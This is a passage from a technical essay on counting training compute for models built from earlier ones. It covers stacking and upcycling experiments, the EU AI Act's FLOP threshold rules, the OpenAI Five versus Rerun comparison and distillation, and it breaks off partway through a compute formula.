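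FLM-101B also shows how full counts overlap. The run produced three models, with full counts of 2.36, 3.57 and 5.18 × 10²² FLOP. These add up to 11.1 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute the project used. The small model was also of some use. A 16-billion-parameter version with additional training on factual knowledge scored 44.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the full-size model scored 28.3.

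### The European Union's rule

Regulators face the same problem when a law sets a threshold in FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

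As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a model incorporates existing weights, for example as its starting weights, the provider has to include all the compute that trained them. The Commission makes no exception for openly released weights, and doesn't let providers divide a source model's training compute among the models that reuse it.

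Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later grows it into a larger one with another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither run alone crosses the threshold, but the larger model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP does. If regulators counted only the compute added for each model, a company could stay below any threshold by splitting its training across enough models.

The Commission exempts some of the compute behind a model from the general rule. Providers have to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including the samples they discard. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, all 100 count. They can leave out synthetic data that anyone can access, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They can also leave out safety tests and other evaluations, the training of a teacher model used for distillation, and research that improves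 the model only through what people learn from it. Providers do have to count publicly available weights, which is odd given the exemption for public synthetic data. The reason given for that exemption is practical, and it doesn't apply to weights, because a provider knows which weights it has used.

Providers use a narrower definition for models that don't pose systemic risk, counting only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous for ordinary measurement error, but far smaller than the gap between a marginal and a full count for a model like Apertus 1.5.

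The European Commission calls its list of exclusions provisional and says it will review the guidelines as technology develops and it gains experience with enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has also published answers to frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these answers cover how compute thresholds relate to the classification of systemic risk.

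A full count suits this rule because the Commission uses compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, though it admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy". A model's abilities don't depend on who paid for the first part of its training, or on how many other models share that part. If ten more developers built on the same source, Apertus 1.5's shared count would fall, but the model would not become less capable.

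A measure of algorithmic progress compares methods, so it requires an estimate of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, which the EU's rule does not require. It also has to specify what a developer has at the start, because the same method can need 0.55 units of compute for a developer who owns the source model and 1.05 for one who doesn't. That difference doesn't matter for the legal threshold, which applies to a finished model.

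A full count can also overstate capability. In the upcycling comparison above, a model trained with a total of 220% of the dense budget performed only as well as one trained from scratch with 120%. If the same ratio held at the scale of the EU threshold, an upcycled model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as capable as a model trained from scratch with 6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. This may be an acceptable error for a safety rule, since the rule would only cover a few extra models that are weaker than models trained from scratch with the same compute. For a measure of progress, the full count would be correct, because this route to a mixture-of-experts model used more compute than it needed to.

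## Measuring the saving against training from scratch

Every gain in the previous section depends on C₀, the compute that training from scratch would have needed. Researchers can't measure C₀ by growing a model, so they have to train a second model from scratch or estimate how one would have performed. Small choices in that comparison can make the saving appear or disappear.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

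Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the 1.1-billion-parameter test from *Stacking Your Transformers*, the stacked model's final loss was only 2.4% lower than the scratch model's, but Du and colleagues calculate that training from scratch takes 49.1% more compute to reach the same loss. If poor training settings had raised the scratch model's loss by 2.4%, stacking would have appeared to save just as much compute even if it saved none.

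Both models therefore need the same training data and equally careful tuning. Comparing the scratch model with somebody else's also helps show whether it is unusually weak. After 100 billion tokens, the scratch model in this test averaged 50.1% on seven benchmarks. Pythia-1B, an openly released model of similar size, averaged 50.5% after the same number of tokens. The two were trained on different data, but the scratch model at least wasn't unusually weak.

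The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is harder to handle fairly. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of training and lower it almost to zero by the end, and models tend to reach their best performance only at the end of that decline. A model halfway through a long schedule therefore does worse than one that used the same compute to finish a shorter schedule. Measuring the loss of a model trained from scratch partway through its schedule makes training from scratch look less efficient than it is.

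The scratch model's size matters too. It can match the grown model's size or be whatever size performs best for the compute available. A same-size baseline suits a developer who needs a model of exactly that size, perhaps because it has to run with little compute. For measuring algorithmic progress, the best scratch model for the compute budget is the better baseline, because C₀ is supposed to be the least compute the old method needs to reach a given performance.

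These two baselines can differ widely. In their longest run, Du and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on 750 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the first 700 billion tokens took 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that much compute is a model with about 3.8 billion parameters trained on 76 billion tokens. That model would presumably beat the smaller one, whether or not the smaller one had started from a stack.

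### Speedup, saving and gain

Papers on growth report their results in different units. Du and colleagues use the speedup:

speedup = C₀/C − 1

where C is the compute used with growth, including the source model's training. If s is the speedup, the compute-equivalent gain is 1 + s and the saving is s/(1 + s).

The paper's main result is for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model trained from scratch used 300 billion tokens, and the stacked model reached the same loss after 194 billion. The gain is 300/194 = 1.55, which is a speedup of 54.6% or a saving of 35%. The table converts this result and three others from the paper.

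| Model | Speedup | Gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, stacked | 54.6% | 1.55× | 35% |
| 1.1 billion, stacked | 49.1% | 1.49× | 33% |
| 410 million, stacked, at 700 billion tokens | 31.0% | 1.31× | 24% |
| 1.1 billion, random new layers | −25.7% | 0.74× | −35% |

A negative saving means that growth used more compute than training from scratch.

bert2BERT reports a saving of 45.2%, which converts to a speedup of 82%, larger than the 54.6% speedup. The two speedups still aren't directly comparable, because the bert2BERT figure is marginal and the 54.6% is a full figure.

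### The stacking experiments of 2024

Including the compute used to train the source model makes little difference to the 7-billion-parameter result. As in the smaller test, that training used about as much compute as training the target on 2.5 billion tokens, and leaving it out would only raise the gain from 1.55× to 1.57×. Including it is still right, because stacking an untrained source gave no gain.

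The speedup depends far more on the growth method. In the comparison of growth operators at 1.1 billion parameters, three variants beat training from scratch, with speedups of 46.6% to 49.1%, while the other five ranged from −0.7% to −25.7%. An average across growth methods would therefore mean little. The paper's larger tests all used stacking.

Stacking kept its advantage in those tests. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the speedup was 48.6% at 180 billion tokens and 54.5% at 240 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 40.8% at 160 billion tokens and between 53% and 56% from 220 billion onwards. The speedup was about 60% for Samba, a model that alternates Transformer-style attention layers with layers of another kind.

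Benchmark results are consistent with this. The stacked 3-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% after 290 billion tokens, while the scratch model averaged 54.4% after 400 billion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, they averaged 57.3% and 55.8%. This suggests a gain of roughly 1.4× or more at that size, though the stacked model didn't win on every benchmark.

The results are less favourable for the long run with 410 million parameters, where the speedup fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion. Stacking saved 400 − 400/1.531 = 139 billion tokens at the earlier point and 700 − 700/1.31 = 166 billion at the later one, a slight increase for a much longer run. If the saving had stayed at 139 billion tokens, the speedup at 700 billion would have been 25%, not far below the measured figure. At this length, stacking works mostly like a fixed saving, which is a smaller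 share of a longer run.

Du and colleagues are more optimistic. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the difference in loss between the two models and projected that stacking would still help after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they trained on.

Du and colleagues also concede that their runs did not complete their learning-rate schedules. They planned long runs and trained until more urgent jobs needed the hardware, so both the stacked and the scratch models were unfinished when they were compared. The measured speedup may therefore be wrong in either direction. Loss changes slowly while the learning rate is high, and when the curve is flat, a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute. That would exaggerate the speedup. But the stacked model after 194 billion tokens was at an earlier point in its schedule than the scratch model after 300 billion, which would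 understate the speedup. The 1.55× figure is best read as a comparison of two models in mid-training. Determining the speedup for fully trained models would take pairs of runs that each finish their schedule.

### Tests with completed schedules

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) had already run such a test on a smaller scale in *No Train No Gain*. They examined several methods meant to speed up training, among them the stacking method from StackBERT, and found that some of the original papers, including the StackBERT paper, had compared finished models with unfinished ones.

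Comparing a stacked model with a scratch model after the same number of steps can overstate the saving. Suppose both train for 100,000 steps and end up equally good, but the stacked model takes 70 hours instead of 100 because its early steps pass through a smaller network. The apparent saving is 30%, but a scratch run planned for 70 hours would have lowered its learning rate sooner and might have done equally well. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate 70 hours into a 100-hour run is still about a fifth of its peak.

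Kaddour and colleagues avoided this by fixing the budget first. They gave every method 6, 12 or 24 hours and tied the learning rate to the time used, so that every run finished its schedule when its time ran out. They calculated time by multiplying the number of steps by the time each step takes on a reference machine. For stacking, the budget covered the small stages as well as the large one, so the comparison with a baseline of the same size counted all the training. They trained a version of BERT with 120 million parameters and T5-Base, another language model from Google.

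Here are the T5 scores on a benchmark of written instructions:

| Budget | From scratch | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Six hours of stacking beat twelve hours of training from scratch, so the gain at that level of performance was more than 2×. But stacking did not reach the scratch model's 24-hour score even in 24 hours, so the gain at that level was below 1×. The same method on the same model can therefore have a very large gain or none, depending on the level of performance used for the comparison.

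Stacking did better on other measures. It was the only method that consistently reached a lower training loss than the baseline, although the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the stacked BERT scored 79.4 after 24 hours, against 78.3 for the baseline. The baseline's scores varied by about 1.1 points between repeated runs, so that difference is weak evidence that stacking helped.

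Kaddour and colleagues found smaller gains than the original papers did because they completed their schedules. This doesn't explain why the gains shrank between 6 and 24 hours, since the schedules were complete at every budget. The likelier reason is that a head start matters less as training goes on, as in the 410-million-parameter run.

The experiment was small, using at most one day on a single graphics card. Du and colleagues cite it as a reason for their 750-billion-token run, which showed that stacking can keep some advantage for much longer than a day. But their larger runs are no substitute for completed training schedules.

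### A scaling law for upcycling

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) gives a formula that predicts the gain from upcycling, based on the amount of training before and after the conversion. Liew, Kato and Takase trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and upcycled them into mixture-of-experts models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of both model types. In each run, they held the learning rate constant for most of the training and lowered it only at the end. They could therefore branch off from a saved model at any point and finish the schedule there, which let them compare finished models without a new run for every length.

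Their formula for the upcycled model's loss is

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens the dense source trained on, D₂ the number used after upcycling and N the size of the source. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

Unusually, the exponent of D₂ contains D₁. More source training gives the upcycled model a better start, because D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller, but it also makes the model learn more slowly afterwards. With the fitted values, the exponent's size is 0.068 for a source trained on 1 billion tokens and 0.063 for one trained on 1 trillion. Liew and colleagues suggest that the copied experts in a heavily trained model are already close to a good solution, which makes it hard for them to diverge and specialise. They call this an intuition and offer no theory for it.

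They use the fit to calculate a threshold number of tokens. Suppose the source model trains on some number of tokens, and the upcycled model then trains on the same number again. The upcycled model is better than a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on that number of tokens if the number is below the threshold, and worse if it is above. With a 1-billion-parameter source and eight experts, the threshold is about 4 billion tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter source, their formula gives slightly more than 1 billion, but this extrapolates beyond the models they trained.

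This threshold is where the marginal gain equals 1×. The full gain there is lower because it also counts the compute used to train the source model. Each token takes 1.75 times as much compute in the upcycled model as in the dense one, so the source's training adds 1/1.75 = 57% to the total, and the full gain is 1/1.57 = 0.64×.

The next table uses the formula to estimate gains for other cases, with a source model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

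| Tokens after upcycling | Tokens from scratch for the same loss | Marginal gain | Full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6 billion | 3.6× | 0.06× |
| 10 billion | 16 billion | 1.6× | 0.24× |
| 100 billion | 85 billion | 0.85× | 0.54× |

As training after upcycling gets longer, the marginal gain shrinks until it disappears, while the full gain rises but stays below 1× throughout the table. After a short run, the marginal gain is high because it leaves out the compute used to train the dense model. The full gain is low because it includes the dense model's 100 billion training tokens, and a much shorter run from scratch would have matched the result.

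Liew and colleagues also compared upcycling with the best model trained from scratch on the same total compute. They used the fitted formulas to choose the model size and the split between dense and upcycled training. Training from scratch did better, so they advise a developer without an existing model not to upcycle. This agrees with the earlier calculation from "Sparse Upcycling", which gave a full gain well below 1×.

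### Growing late from an almost empty model

Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, reports a far larger saving from planned growth. The source model has one Transformer layer or none, and with none it can do little more than predict the next token from the current one. The source model trains for 80% of the run, and then the developer adds all the remaining layers at once, with random weights or as copies of the single layer. In GPT-2-style models with up to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters, this saved about 80% of the compute, which Bu calls a fivefold acceleration.

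The arithmetic is simple. If the small model trains for a fraction τ of the steps, the run uses

τ × N_small/N_large + (1 − τ)

of the compute that full-size training would take. With τ = 0.8 and a small model of negligible size, this is 0.2, or a gain of 5×. For the 7-billion-parameter model, whose source had 0.15 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.217 and a gain of 4.6×. For the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, the source had 39 million, nearly all of them in the layers that handle the vocabulary. The gain is then only 2.2×. The fivefold figure holds for small models only if those layers don't count.

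The final loss also isn't quite equal. The grown models ended within 0.2% of full-size training at 7 billion parameters and within 0.5% at 124 million. In the 1.1-billion-parameter stacking test, a 2.4% difference in loss corresponded to 49% of compute. At that rate, these gaps correspond to a few percent of compute at 7 billion parameters and somewhat under 10% at 124 million, which is small compared with a gain of 4.6×.

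Bu tested whether the last 20% of the run could alone account for the grown model's performance by training a full-size model from scratch for only as many steps as the grown model had after its expansion, with a complete schedule of its own. The grown model did significantly better, so it had kept some benefit from the shallow phase, even though its loss jumped when the new layers were added.

How much growth can save depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate and a late drop, a GPT-2-style model could grow as late as 80% of the way through training and still catch up with a model trained at full size. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early on, it failed to catch up if it grew after about the halfway point. By the formula above, this lowers the largest possible gain from about 5× to about 2×. Schedules can therefore hide a real saving as well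 as create a false one, and the cosine schedule in the stacking experiments may have reduced growth's advantage. *From Growing to Looping* takes a similar precaution by choosing run lengths so that every model reaches its full depth before the learning rate begins its final drop.

Bu also criticises earlier work for comparing the grown model's compute with the scratch model's without counting the small model's. This criticism is fair for bert2BERT and LiGO, but it seems mistaken for "Stacking Your Transformers", which Bu also lists. Du and colleagues say in that paper that they always add the small model's compute to the grown model's, and that they start their curves at 2.5 billion tokens for this reason.

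The two papers conflict more seriously over growing a model from a single layer. Du and colleagues found that this was worse than training from scratch, while Bu found that it was the best choice. The experiments differ in the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the time of growth, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Bu also trained all the language models on a single collection of web text. A gain of 4× or more deserves some caution until other groups reproduce it on other data.

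### Longer runs and larger models

The evidence on longer training looks contradictory. Stacking lost much of its advantage in the 24-hour tests and part of it in the 750-billion-token run. Mallik and colleagues also saw the largest gains below 20 tokens per parameter, but Bu reports gains that increase with scale.

The timing of growth is part of the explanation. In the 410-million-parameter run, the model grew after 10 billion source tokens, no matter how long the target trained. If the resulting head start is worth h tokens and the scratch run takes D tokens, the gain is D/(D − h), which approaches 1 as D increases. Bu instead keeps the model small for a fixed share τ of the run. The gain is then about 1/(1 − τ) at any run length, if the large model can still catch up before the run ends. Bu found that catching up took about 16 billion tokens whether the model grew at 10% or 60% of the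 run. If that holds generally, long runs leave more room for late growth than short ones.

Du and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the source's training that goes in the opposite direction. It gives 11 billion source tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, but fewer than 7 billion for one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. In both cases the source would use less than 1% of the compute. With so little source training, a very long run would probably gain little.

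The results for model size are more encouraging. Du and colleagues saw no decline in the saving between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Bu found gains of 3× to 5× in two other families of models and a better scaling exponent, meaning that loss falls faster as compute increases. But those tests used 50 or 100 training tokens per parameter for every model, so the models trained from scratch weren't the best possible for their compute budgets. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also finds that growth can improve the exponent in compute-optimal training, which is a harder baseline.

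An improved exponent would matter a great deal. Suppose that training from scratch gives a loss of a × C^(−b) and growth gives a′ × C^(−b′), ignoring the part of the loss that no training can remove. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = (a/a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1).

If b′ is larger than b, the gain keeps rising with compute. If b′ is 5% larger, the gain rises by a factor of 10^0.05 = 1.12 for every tenfold increase in compute. Any figure for the gain from growth would then need to include the scale at which it applies, as with the earlier comparison of LSTMs and Transformers.

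Growth might also do more than provide a head start. In very deep Transformers, the upper layers tend to contribute little, a problem known as the curse of depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that models grown by gradual stacking make better use of their depth. A grown model would then differ from a scratch model even after both had trained for a long time.

All of this favours growth that developers plan in advance, starting from models with little training or very few layers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites further work by Liew and Kato showing that the more training a model has had, the less it benefits from additional pretraining. This matches the upcycling law, and it means we can infer little from a good result for planned growth about the saving from reusing a finished model like Mistral-Nemo.

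None of the scratch comparisons described here goes beyond 7 billion parameters. When growth works, a direct comparison needs a scratch run that uses at least as much compute as the grown model. Few developers will pay for that at full scale, and Li and colleagues decided not to for FLM-101B. For the largest grown models, C₀ therefore has to be estimated from a scaling law fitted to much smaller models. Since a 2.4% difference in loss can correspond to half the compute, even a good fit leaves the gain quite uncertain.

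## The OpenAI Five case: reuse that saved compute by one comparison and cost it by another

Developers seldom retrain a large reused model from scratch, but OpenAI did in 2019. It had spent ten months training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, keeping its weights through more than twenty changes to the network and the game. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights on the final setup. Rerun used about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five and became the stronger player.

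In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base in a match that lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing against copies of itself while the training program adjusted its weights to favour actions that led to higher rewards. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

### Surgery on a model in training

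*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why the setup kept changing. The developers improved the network and its training as they learned more. They also began with a simplified game and gradually added items and actions. Finally, Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, kept releasing new versions, and the system had to play the latest one to face human professionals.

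The setup changed roughly every two weeks. Training a new model after each change would have taken too long, so the developers converted the old weights to fit the new setup, a process they called surgery. When they gave the network new inputs, such as the time until certain creatures appear, they set the weights on those inputs to zero so that the converted network played exactly as before. "Net2Net" also enlarges networks without changing the function they compute.

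The developers couldn't always preserve the network's behavior exactly. In August 2018 they doubled the width of its main layer, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Because this layer feeds its output back into itself, setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units identical. Large random weights would have disrupted play, so the developers used the largest ones that didn't noticeably reduce the system's skill.

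OpenAI phased in new actions. When it first let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, the network made worse decisions than the old hand-written rule. Its whole strategy then began to adapt to games full of bad decisions, and its skill fell. OpenAI fixed this by allowing the new action in a small share of practice games and slowly raising the share to 100%.

Surgery also left obsolete parts in the network, because it could rarely remove them. For example, 128 parameters remained from a discarded experiment. A developer later found that setting them to zero made the system win about 55% of games against the unmodified version.

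### One clean run or twenty restarts

Berner and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, when it beat OG. Rerun used 150 ± 5, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

The clean run, Rerun, therefore needed about a fifth as much compute. But it took two months, and the developers had made about twenty major surgeries. Berner and colleagues' naive estimate is that training from scratch after each surgery would have taken 40 months instead of 10. At 150 petaflop/s-days per run, twenty runs would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days.

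A third comparison starts from the last major surgery, on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG. At the project's average rate, eight days of training would have used about 34 petaflop/s-days. If the 5 April model is the source model, this is the marginal count for the model that beat OG.

| What the developer could do instead | Compute for the alternative | Compute with reuse | Gain from reuse |
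|---|---|---|---|
| Train once, on the final setup | 150 | 770 | 0.19× |
| Train from scratch after each of 20 surgeries | 3,000 | 770 | 3.9× |
| Train from scratch after the last surgery only | 150 | about 34 | about 4.4× |

Only the 770 and the 150 are OpenAI's measurements. The 3,000 is especially rough. OpenAI's list of successful surgeries and major changes to the game has 15 dates after the start of training, and 15 restarts would take 2,250 units, for a gain of 2.9×. Early restarts would also have needed less than 150 units each, since they only had to reach the system's skill at the time. But a restart mid-project could not have used the final, presumably better, training settings.

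Reuse breaks even at about five full-length runs, because 770/150 = 5.1. If four or fewer restarts after the first run would have been enough, training from scratch each time would have used less compute. Berner and colleagues concede that they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart.

All these figures leave out most of the computing work because they cover only the machines that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the project's cost. A similar number of graphics processors chose moves in the practice games, and ordinary processors ran the game. The proportion of machines updating weights to machines choosing moves was similar in both runs, so including the machines that chose moves would raise both totals without changing the fivefold ratio much.

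### Why neither alternative was available

Nobody could have started Rerun in June 2018. The final version of the game did not exist yet, and the developers still had to train OpenAI Five to learn which inputs, actions and training settings they would use. Berner and colleagues say that a clean run from the beginning would have been ideal but was impossible for this reason. They also say that surgery has little use when a developer knows the final task from the start.

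The developers could in principle have restarted training after every change, but the project would have been very different. Some additions matter only at a high level of play, so the developers needed a strong model to test them, and training each new model to that level would have taken weeks. A model restarted in April would also not have been ready for the match with OG.

After OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018, OpenAI wanted to train at a larger scale, but a single model was already using most of the project's compute, which left little for separate runs. According to OpenAI's announcement after the match with OG, it could only increase the scale by training that model for longer.

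### How Rerun became a fivefold efficiency gain

Hernandez and Brown included the two runs in their table of efficiency gains, alongside ImageNet, machine translation and Go. They treat OpenAI Five as the original system and Rerun as the improved one, which gives a 5× gain in two months, or a doubling of efficiency every 25 days. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall about 25,000-fold in a year.

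Hernandez and Brown don't extrapolate in this way. They mark the Dota 2 and Go figures with an asterisk and explain that these short-term gains came mostly from one research group and so belong to a different regime from the slower trends in image recognition and translation. They add in an appendix that a "hard to pin portion" of OpenAI Five's extra compute came from the changing game.

They still use the result as one reason to think that the 25-fold ImageNet gain, which they used to estimate effective compute, is probably too low for the largest AI systems. Another fivefold gain in Dota 2 over five years would be enough to beat the rate of progress on ImageNet.

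The 25-day figure depends on when Rerun ended. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post about the same research, puts Rerun three months after OpenAI Five, not two. The discrepancy probably arises because Berner and colleagues give Rerun's end date as 12 June in one place and 12 July in another. July must be right, because Rerun began on 18 May and its developers changed a training setting on day 42, in late June. A fivefold gain in the 90 days between the match and 12 July gives a doubling time of about 39 days.

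The starting date matters far more. Most of the lessons behind Rerun came from the ten months before the match rather than the weeks after it. The same fivefold gain took 322 days when measured from the start of OpenAI Five's training to the start of Rerun's. At that rate, efficiency would have doubled every 4.6 months, or increased about sixfold per year.

The size of the gain depends on how OpenAI chose to handle changes. Berner and colleagues point out that, after five months, they could have restarted from random weights instead of performing surgery. The usual count would then have excluded the first five months, although the whole project would have used the same compute. If the second half of training had used half of the 770 units and reached the same skill, Hernandez and Brown would have found a gain of 2.6× instead of 5×. Berner and colleagues therefore advise readers to take OpenAI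 Five's compute figure "with a large grain of salt", but they express no such reservation about Rerun's.

In this entry, counting the reused compute makes progress look faster because OpenAI Five is the older system, and its full count raises the compute that Hernandez and Brown attribute to old methods. If they used the marginal count of 34 units instead, Rerun would appear to need more than four times as much compute as OpenAI Five.

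### How much of the fivefold gain is algorithmic

A measure of algorithmic progress needs a figure that nobody has measured. Let X be the compute that the methods of June 2018 would need to reach OpenAI Five's final skill in one run from scratch on the final version of the game. The measured ratio is then the product of two factors:

770/150 = (770/X) × (X/150)

The factor X/150 is the algorithmic gain, and 770/X is the effect of OpenAI Five's training route, which included changes to the game and surgeries on the model. If X were 450, better methods would account for a gain of 3× and the route for the remaining 1.7×. If X were 150, the methods would not have improved. X could also be larger than 770, which would make the algorithmic gain more than fivefold. The two runs give only the product of the two factors, so X can't be determined from them.

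There is good evidence that OpenAI Five's route used extra compute. It had already used about 600 of its 770 units when Dota 2 version 7.20 changed the map and items in December 2018. Much of what it had learned still applied, but it had to adapt to the new version, which Rerun never had to do. The developers also didn't have the resources for separate experiments at that scale, so they tried out training settings in the main run and reversed the ones that failed. For most systems, such experiments happen outside the final run and aren't counted.

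Surgery may also have done lasting damage. OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower skill level than Rerun reached, and Berner and colleagues leave the problem of avoiding this effect to future work.

Other evidence suggests the methods improved. By OpenAI's figures, the version that lost in August 2018 had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version, and Rerun then beat the OG-winning version using only 150 petaflop/s-days. Surgery can't explain much of the August version's weakness, because little had been done by then. But the August version had a much smaller network and had trained on an older form of the game, so the comparison doesn't give a value for X.

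Some differences are hard to classify. Most of the listed surgeries added inputs or actions that OpenAI chose, and only three of the 15 dates involve a major new version from Valve. Better inputs might count as an improvement in method, because they help a network learn the same game, or as a change in the task, because the network no longer has to work out that information itself.

Batch size, the amount of practice data used for each update, raises a similar problem. In a small test early in training, a batch eight times as large reached a given skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so it saved time but used roughly 8/2.5 = 3.2 times as much compute. OpenAI Five's batches were up to three times as large as Rerun's, so part of its extra compute may have gone toward shortening training time.

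The two runs may not have had the same task. When OpenAI trained a system from scratch with every item available from the start, one powerful item, the Divine Rapier, could cause the system's skill to decline. Skill kept rising when the developers repeated the experiment without it. OpenAI Five had no such trouble, possibly because it encountered the item only after months of training, when its training rewards had changed. Its gradual training may therefore have made some parts of the game easier to learn.

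### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, use OpenAI Five as an example of a wider mismatch between researchers, who usually test reinforcement learning methods from scratch, and large projects, which reuse earlier work through improvised techniques such as surgery. The paper proposes making reuse a normal way of doing research and comparing reuse methods from the same prior computation, including the same trained model and stored data.

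In the paper's experiments on Atari video games, DQN, an early game-playing system, had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of play. Agarwal and colleagues changed how its weights were updated and trained it for another 20 million frames, after which it matched a DQN trained from scratch for 400 million. The gain in frames is 400/20, or 20×, on the marginal count and 400/220, or 1.8×, on the full count.

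They then used the improved DQN to help train a system with a larger network and a newer learning method. This system needed 50 million frames to do about as well as the same design trained from scratch on 100 million, a marginal gain of 2×. Training on 50 million frames took 48 hours on one graphics processor. At the speed reported for a similar DQN, the earlier 220 million frames would have taken about 92 hours. The full gain in processor time is therefore roughly 0.7× (96 hours from scratch divided by 140 hours with reuse).

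The starting point can also change which method looks better. With little training data, the DrQ method beat Rainbow when both started from scratch, but Rainbow won when both learned from an existing system. Two existing systems with similar scores produced students of different quality, although the ranking of the three main transfer methods stayed the same. The rule can therefore be used to identify the better reuse method, but the gain it measures doesn't apply to every existing system.

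For Dota 2, the rule would require a saved copy of OpenAI Five from just before a surgery, and the past versions it practised against. Researchers could then measure progress in surgery directly by starting several methods from that copy and comparing how much compute each needs to reach a chosen skill level in the new version of the game.

The fivefold gain would not qualify as such a comparison, because OpenAI Five had already trained for months before its last stage, while Rerun started from scratch. Rerun could still be one point in a series of runs from scratch, but that would require an earlier run with the older methods, which is the missing X.

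Holding the starting model fixed also leaves open how much of its training compute to count toward each new model. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that recreating a reused system from the beginning may take more compute than ordinary training from scratch. Repeating OpenAI Five's whole training history would take about 770 petaflop/s-days and, if it went as before, produce a weaker player than Rerun.

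## When the earlier model is larger: pruning, distillation and synthetic data

Developers also reuse large models to make small ones, which take less compute to run. They can cut a large model down and retrain what is left (pruning), train a small model to match a large one's predictions (distillation), or train a small model on text that a large one has generated (synthetic data). An informal 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main reason why the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. The effect on training compute is harder to determine, because the large model also uses compute.

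### From a large model to a small one

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe Nvidia's pruning method, Minitron, in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They run 1,024 samples of text through a trained model, measure how strongly each unit responds, and remove the units that respond least, which makes the layers narrower. They can also remove whole layers. Either step damages the model, so they retrain it afterwards.

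Minitron is a form of structured pruning, which leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the network's shape. It preserves more of the model's abilities than structured pruning does, but most hardware runs the pruned network no faster than the original.

In distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student's loss at each position is

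loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a text reads "she drank a cup of tea". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "tea". A teacher might give "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4, so the student learns from the same sentence that coffee was nearly as likely. This is one of several proposed explanations for why distillation works, and researchers haven't settled on one, according to Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

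With synthetic data, the student trains in the ordinary way on text the teacher generated, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or probabilities, so the teacher can belong to another company. People often call this distillation too.

### What the teacher costs

By the usual approximations, the full compute for a distilled model has three parts:

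C ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₜₛ + 6NₜDₜ

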